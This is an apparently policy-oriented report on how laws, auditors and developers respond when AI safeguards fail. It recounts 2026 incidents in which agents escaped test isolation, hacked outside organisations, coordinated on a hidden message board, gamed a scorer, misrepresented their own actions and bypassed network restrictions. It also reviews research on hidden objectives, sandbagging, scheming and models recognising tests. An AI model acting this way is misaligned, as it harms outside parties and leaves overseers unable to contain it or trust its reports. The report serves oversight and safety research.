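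California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. In the passage METR quotes, the framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" tasks that include judging whether safeguards are adequate before deployment, using outside assessors, responding to critical safety incidents, and managing the risk that a model used internally gets around its overseers.

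A developer therefore has to describe how it approaches a failed safeguard, but the law doesn't set a standard for that approach. A bare promise to take appropriate action would count as a description. Because the developer must also follow its framework, the state could more easily enforce a definite promise, such as shutting the model down within 48 hours, and this gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

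Developers can also keep the document they write for the law separate from the policy they actually use. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He expects companies to submit one document for the law and work from another when necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise includes practices that go beyond the legal duties covered by its Frontier Governance Framework. A company that breaks a promise found only in its more ambitious policy may not breach its duty to follow the document it wrote for the law. But SB 53 limits this freedom by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

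California's SB 53 does not provide for inspectors. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use of models. Employees who report a serious danger have legal protection from retaliation. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. SB 53 gives no official the power to order a model off the market.

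SB 53's reporting rules deal with safeguard failures more directly than the rest of the law. Developers must report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such deception is a specific event that the state can look for, and it could serve as the trigger for a fallback. At present it leads only to a report, and developers may keep the model running while they write it.

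The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a developer that discovered after approval that its main safeguard did not work would have had trouble defending a further release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and made the act similar to SB 53.

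The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting period for safety incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office with permanent staff could notice that a framework has no fallback, but the law does not require the developer to add one.

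### Private auditors

Legislators have also looked to private auditors, who may have more technical staff than a state agency. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can show whether a company keeps the records it promised and has staff on duty to answer alerts. But yearly audits are too infrequent to trigger a fallback quickly. If debate training failed the day after an audit and the agent ran continuously, it would complete about 730 twelve-hour runs before the next audit, equivalent to 14 to 28 years of a researcher's work.

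California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had private bodies certify AI models and withdraw certification from models that fell short. The attorney general would have designated these bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage.

Losing certification would then have been a serious penalty that did not depend on a court finding that a safeguard had failed. But developers would have chosen and paid their certifiers, giving certifiers a reason to be lenient. The legal defence could also have protected a developer whose certified technique failed, even though the people injured had no part in the decision to certify it.

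AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would regulate AI auditors. That year's version would have the state enrol them, take complaints about their conduct and restrict them from moving into jobs with companies they had audited. This addresses a weakness of audits that the developer pays for. But the bill would give auditors no power over a model, so a developer could carry on after a damning report, even from an independent auditor.

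The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 relies on auditors as well. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

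- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main passages. The internal team is to make sure "that any issues are remediated", and the board committee has a similar task. The auditor rightly checks whether the safeguards operate as intended. But "issues" could mean anything from a missing log file to a model that evades its monitors, and "remediated" doesn't specify a measure or a deadline.

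Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore use the same safeguard, hire different auditors and reach opposite conclusions, with nobody to settle the disagreement. The accord is not legally enforceable, though The Western Journal reports that its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

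The federal government has also sought to examine models before their public release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order that sets a 30-day review period. A May draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objections. A review before release may catch a safeguard that is already weak, but it will miss one that fails once millions of users start testing it.

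### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed closer inspection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

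Such evaluators could narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what it can prove to outsiders. They could read researchers' messages about a doubtful technique and learn which tests the company decided not to run. Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

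Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank examiners often spotted trouble early and did little about it, which points to the main weakness of his plan. The evaluators would verify and report, but his September plan doesn't let them stop a training run. They may also get less access than promised. thezvi writes that companies have let evaluators in without granting them everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property.

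At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would add powers to compel. The proposal rests on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a link between capabilities and safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and that state agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests. Under the law, a model's training or operation could be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

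This last rule is a success-released restriction, and it covers the training runs that European market powers largely do not. It would be much stronger than any of the American laws above if a government body with its own technical staff did the blocking. thezvi doubts that the testing and auditing rules would have "teeth", because the major developers already test their models and a determined company could game a required risk report. His objection is weaker against a power to block than against a duty to report, but someone still has to decide what counts as a matching improvement.

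In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei suggests a speed limit, which he compares to a "control rod". A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it may help build a more capable one. The wait begins even if nobody has found a fault, and it ends on a fixed date whatever the tests have found. It is useful because it allows time for testing before a faulty model can influence its successor.

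In the debate example, auditors check the model's answers once a quarter. A 90-day wait would almost always include an audit, and a 60-day wait would include one about two times in three. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait, which would include an audit about 15 percent of the time. A company that waited 14 days would need much more frequent checks to benefit from them.

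Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. The legal defence in the original SB 813 does the opposite. Keeping developers liable seems better for an unproven technique, because a developer usually learns of a problem before its certifier does and would still have a reason to act.

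Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A permanent ban would need no fallback for the systems it covers, since nobody could approve them based on an unproven safeguard, but it would still need a test to determine which systems those are.

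### Shared thresholds and the perplexity yardstick

OpenAI has suggested a possible test of this kind. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Mint's *Explained*). OpenAI followed on 30 November with its plan to require proof of safeguards at each threshold, starting with monitorability.

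OpenAI's published score is the logarithm of perplexity. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text of *n* tokens, the score is

−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower score means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the point when models began to consistently solve long-standing mathematical problems. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

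Outsiders cannot verify these figures, an objection InfoCom attributes to TechCrunch. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training, so an outsider would need both the private code and the model to check the figures. Embedded evaluators might be able to repeat the measurement inside OpenAI, but repeating it would not make the result comparable with another company's.

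Even accurately reported scores can mislead, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, they score 0.90 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that difference would look like most of the progress since GPT-4. A developer that wanted to stay on the permitted side of a limit could use longer tokens to report a higher score.

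A regulator could solve much of this by dividing by the number of characters and running every model on its own secret text. Pachocki also believes that developers who are open about their models can find ways to compare them. But a secret text would still favour models trained on similar material, and perplexity would still miss what a model gains after its initial training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. Most of the progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning, so a perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 could have missed much of it.

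Pachocki raises another difficulty, according to Mint. No model can predict a text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. As models approach that score, smaller improvements will mean larger gains in intelligence. Regulators would then have to set the limits closer together, and a small measurement error could let a much more capable model through. thezvi adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

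Proof of safeguards at each threshold would be even harder to define. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. It also cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

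thezvi quotes Altman as saying he would like the companies to discuss perplexity when they meet under the White House Accord to set standards. Those meetings could produce a common measure sooner than Congress could, but they would also let the developers write the test for when they have to stop. Amodei warned in his September essay that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

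## Observed conduct: what AI developers did when safeguards failed

When safeguards failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. Anthropic had previously made a firmer commitment, but withdrew it less than five months before the year's best-documented failure.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to theaimonitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, Anthropic promised in earlier versions not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. This if-then commitment could also have worked as a fallback if Anthropic had found partway through a training run that a safeguard was inadequate.

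Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In it, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. That promise came due in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The current policy specified which capabilities would call for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also promised. A company has good reason to revise a policy it wrote before it understood its models, but Anthropic discussed this change in a marked-up PDF without flagging it in the main version history, so few readers would have noticed that the promise was gone.

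Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the main pledge as well. Anthropic replaced it with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, regular Risk Reports, and commitments that depend more on what rival developers do. The company argued that if a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the others set the pace, and the careful developer can do less of the safety research that advanced models require.

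theaimonitor calls this a serious argument and accepts that a hard stop may be too brittle when capabilities emerge unevenly and tests lag behind. It replies that a stop controlled by the company becomes negotiable just when the company most needs it, so someone outside should have the authority to halt a model. The history supports that reply. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and could have made the same argument then, but keeping the pledge had probably become more expensive by 2026.

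Dropping the pledge did not end unilateral restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sharply critical of Anthropic, cites Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. If so, Anthropic accepted this loss during the same months that it dropped its promise to delay. The new policy let it decide which delays were worthwhile.

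### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

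Several layers of safeguards failed together. The agents got out of their isolated environment, set up a message board and pursued the attack even though some of them recognised that it was outside their task. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

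OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical incident report. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and repaired it. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

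The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice the misbehaviour for weeks. OpenAI's later account shows that some staff had noticed, but the information did not reach the people who could act on it. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate concerns, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

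The delay may also have made the model worse. OpenAI found that training reinforced attempts to probe its infrastructure, which became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. The model it tested in the July evaluations had therefore learned in an environment where the safeguards were already failing. A buffer in a fallback's trigger is meant to prevent this kind of lasting damage.

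Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. On 20 July OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and began containment. It made its role public on 21 July.

### The August pause

OpenAI first quarantined the research model and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed other work case by case. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

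OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The hold was therefore meant to end once this work succeeded, although neither of the company's August posts on the subject names a test the run had to pass. OpenAI still described the run as on hold on 26 August. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company restarted it two days later.

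OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might be one. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard, and this part of its response was a reasonable application of the published rule.

The framework did not call for a two-week pause after a containment failure, and OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision to take the time it needed. Sam Altman gave another reason, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by thezvi). The pause therefore had at least three causes: the breach, Astra's capabilities and the behaviour of other models. It is impossible to tell which would have been enough on its own, so the episode is poor evidence of how OpenAI would respond to another containment failure.

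### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings and help identify improvements. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

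They reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

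In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had succeeded in misrepresenting some of their own actions, though only on a small scale. This is the most troubling finding for anyone designing a trigger, because an audit based on such transcripts could miss the behaviour it was meant to detect. OpenAI later recommended that developers store transcripts where nobody can alter them. This would protect a transcript after the system writes it, but would not correct one that was false from the start.

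METR's investigation could not show that OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the missed warning in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The planned repairs were also out of scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

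OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

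### The failure of network isolation in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The harm was much smaller than in July, but the incident violated an assumption in a written safety case. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", OpenAI wrote in a report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

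The monitoring produced an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. If the alert fell under OpenAI's August rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed. A rule that pauses a run only when nobody answers an alert would not have helped, because the reviewer had answered this one.

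OpenAI later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It made restarting conditional on validating that the gap was closed and on further security testing. These conditions are more specific than those for the August hold, but OpenAI again judged whether it had met them. It added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access.

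OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalized the behaviour. A developer could easily have cited that penalty as a reason to continue. Of OpenAI's responses in 2026, this came closest to treating a failed technique as a reason to give up a model.

ITHome reports that OpenAI said in November that the wider halt had lasted 11 days. If it began when OpenAI announced it, around 25 September, the work resumed in early October. The end of the halt attracted little notice, and InfoCom reports that TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI at the end of November whether it was continuing.

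ITHome reports that OpenAI's 35-second stop control is built into the systems that run the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own shutdown mechanism. This is a sensible fix for the failure of an automatic stop, but someone still has to give the order.

The September failure also shows that testing for the last problem is a limited way to confirm a repair. In earlier work on a model built for long tasks, OpenAI had turned observed failures into new tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. This is a good way to prevent a known failure from recurring. But OpenAI spent part of the summer strengthening and attacking its own research environments, and an agent still found a different way out within a month after the largest run restarted.

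### A withheld release and a delayed start

Eight days after the network failure, news broke that OpenAI had halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers, and OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI found the problem before customers relied on the model, so stopping was easier than a withdrawal would have been. The case is encouraging because staff raised the concerns and the company acted on them at a commercial cost. It does not show whether OpenAI would have withdrawn the model if the same evidence had emerged a month after release.

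Anthropic also had containment failures. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organizations during evaluations. At the end of August, it said it had suspended cyber evaluations by outside partners and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic announced its longer delay later, on 30 November, when Amodei said the company had pushed back the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so there was not yet a model whose safeguards could have failed. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company wanted to improve the alignment of its models and its protection against theft, and moved more than 100 additional employees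 to safety work.

Amodei promised a longer delay if the company was still unhappy with its safety and security work in January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another during testing. These restrictions are stronger in form than a promise to react to harm, because they start before the harm and last until the developer is satisfied, but their weakness is that Anthropic decides what would satisfy it.

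Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so investors can have some confidence that Anthropic moved the date. The prospectus does not prove that the extra weeks made Anthropic's safeguards adequate.

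### Required and chosen responses

The table separates what published commitments called for from what the companies decided at the time. In each case the company judged for itself when it was safe to continue.

| Episode | Published commitment | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach | Required safeguards for Astra once it might be Critical, but no general pause | Paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
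| OpenAI's largest planned run | Required no hold after a breach | Held the run to gather more evidence | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI's network failure | August rule called for a pause within 30 minutes if the alert was critical; September guidelines called for pausing all affected runs | Stopped the run, then paused other work on the most capable models | 11 days for the wider halt |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Required safeguards for dangerous capabilities, with no specific rule for this behaviour | Withheld the release | No end date reported |
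| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | Pause pledge already dropped | Suspended outside evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's next model | Pause pledge already dropped | Delayed pretraining | At least six weeks |

Even where a rule existed, it is hard to tell whether it caused the response. OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently decided" on the wider halt in September, which sounds more like a new decision than a plan taking effect automatically. But the halt closely matches what OpenAI's September guidelines recommend when a new problem undermines a safety case, so the guidelines and the decision probably reflect the same thinking.

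The companies stopped work more often than their published promises required, which is evidence that developers will sometimes slow down without a law. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping the pledge, but both companies paused anyway.

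The pauses were short, however. Amodei noted that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a delay of two to six weeks reduces a company's lead without necessarily putting it behind a competitor. In September, OpenAI was able to find and close a gap in its network. If alignment training had failed instead, the repair might have taken a year, or OpenAI might not have known how long it would take. None of these cases shows whether a company would keep its best model switched off for that long unless an outside body forced it to.

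The law played a smaller part, mainly by requiring developers to report serious incidents. They must do so within 15 days, or two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in a separate incident, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company but would not say when it arrived, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

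### Failures that nobody noticed

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the activity on the wiki. Other failures were discovered only because someone looked for them. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and disclosed them nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

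Failures that leave traces outside the model are more likely to be discovered. An intrusion produces server logs and often a complaint from the victim. A model that deliberately gives slightly poor research advice produces neither, and staff may attribute its mistakes to the difficulty of the problem. The 2026 cases are therefore much better evidence about containment than about the subtler alignment failures that matter to the debate safety case.

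Comparing companies by their number of incidents is risky. Suppose two developers each have ten serious failures in a year. One monitors nearly everything, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds two and publishes one. The first will look eight times as dangerous, although it has the better safeguards. If regulators imposed a fallback based only on disclosed incidents, they would put the first developer at a disadvantage for finding and publishing more of its failures.

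METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That figure is a minimum, and because nobody knows the total number of failures, it cannot show what share of them developers catch. It also does not show how often developers act on the failures they catch. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data. Such investigations could explain a known failure much better than six days on site allowed, but they could begin only after someone had noticed the failure.

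## Experiments: whether anyone can tell that a safety technique has failed

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and measure how often other people find it. Nobody can count the real failures that companies never notice, but the results of these games give some idea of how often a fallback triggered by failure would take effect if an audit had to detect the failure.

### Searching for a planted flaw

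In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of people to find it. The goal was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams succeeded.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an AI investigator the same challenge. It could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It found the goal in 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

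Those experiments used one model with one flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training taught the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

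The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using conversation alone and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all the tools, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than about two percentage points.

If four quarterly audits each had an independent 22.2 percent chance of finding a flaw, at least one would find it in about 63 percent of years. But repeated audits are not independent if they use the same method. The investigator found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, but in 15 of 16 with a tool that automatically tried many different openings for the model's answers. A regulator would gain more from varying the method than from repeating an audit that had found nothing.

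Interpretability tools matter especially for the debate safety case, where the developer's researchers might suspect from the model's internal workings that it is holding back arguments. In AuditBench, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession, partly because noisy results can lead an investigator to pursue false leads.

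The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not Anthropic's strongest model, and a stronger one might do more with the same tools. In other respects the test was easy. The investigator had ten guesses, and a deliberately planted flaw may leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training. Every model also had a flaw, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound model. A regulator would need to know that rate before using an audit as grounds for a shutdown.

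### Detecting deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, did include sound models. Sandbagging is when a model hides how capable it is. Exploration hacking, the main threat to the debate safety case, is similar in that the model performs below its ability during training.

One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the organisers could use to confirm the hidden ability. The other three were honest, although two had odd, harmless habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

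The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they recommended for deployment was a sandbagger. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two out of five correctly. If they had called every model honest, they would have been right about three.

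In the first phase the auditors correctly suspected one of the two sandbaggers, but in the second they became unsure about it. They did not have time to train it on the test where it underperformed, which later analysis suggests would probably have exposed it. The experiment was small, with only one team of auditors, and the team that built the models had deliberately designed them to fool the auditors. Accidental sandbagging might be easier to find, particularly if the model reasons about it in writing, but a company that wanted to pass an outside test could still design its models to fool auditors.

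Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A fallback could use this difference by having the developer promise to apply such training before every capability test, whether or not anyone suspected the model. Nobody would then have to prove sandbagging. However, the training needs a correct answer from the same kind of task, because Taylor and colleagues found that examples from other tasks did not work. In the debate example, the questions may be too difficult for staff to provide a correct answer.

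### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is another source of unreliable results. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to consult written rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments for "covert actions", meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the following rates:

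| Model | Covert actions, before training | Covert actions, after | Mentions of being tested, before | Mentions of being tested, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The training appears to have worked very well, but the models also became more likely to mention being tested. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. o3 took covert actions more often when they removed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they added such thoughts.

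The models' stated awareness of being tested cannot explain the whole drop in covert actions. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every case where it mentioned a test after training, that would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. The models may also have recognised tests without writing this down, and no such calculation can limit how much of the drop that explains.

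The improvement was smaller in more ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent in conversations representative of real use. OpenAI cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable, but a developer that relied on the first tests could easily have expected too much of the technique. OpenAI also acknowledges that training may remove scheming or merely teach a model to conceal it, and that the two "look the same from the outside".

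Evaluation awareness can also rise without any safety training. In an experimental training run meant only to improve capabilities, the share of answers that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent. A test that was informative when reviewers approved the safety case may therefore become less informative as the developer continues to train the model.

The rate at which newer models show awareness of being evaluated varies widely from test to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, the rate for Astra was 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour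 it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend a blocking threshold for evaluation awareness. If a developer set it at 10 percent, Astra would stay below it on the replayed coding tasks and far exceed it on Apollo's tests. Such a threshold is of little use unless the developer also specifies the test and the reasoning setting.

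OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour in the simulation. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence of a real improvement, although the check could exclude only tasks where the awareness appeared in the models' reasoning.

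### Reading a model's reasoning

Several of these checks depend on a model's written reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed two measures of its usefulness. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They found high monitorability in several frontier models working on difficult problems. Their method measures how models reason by default and does not test whether a model could evade a monitor.

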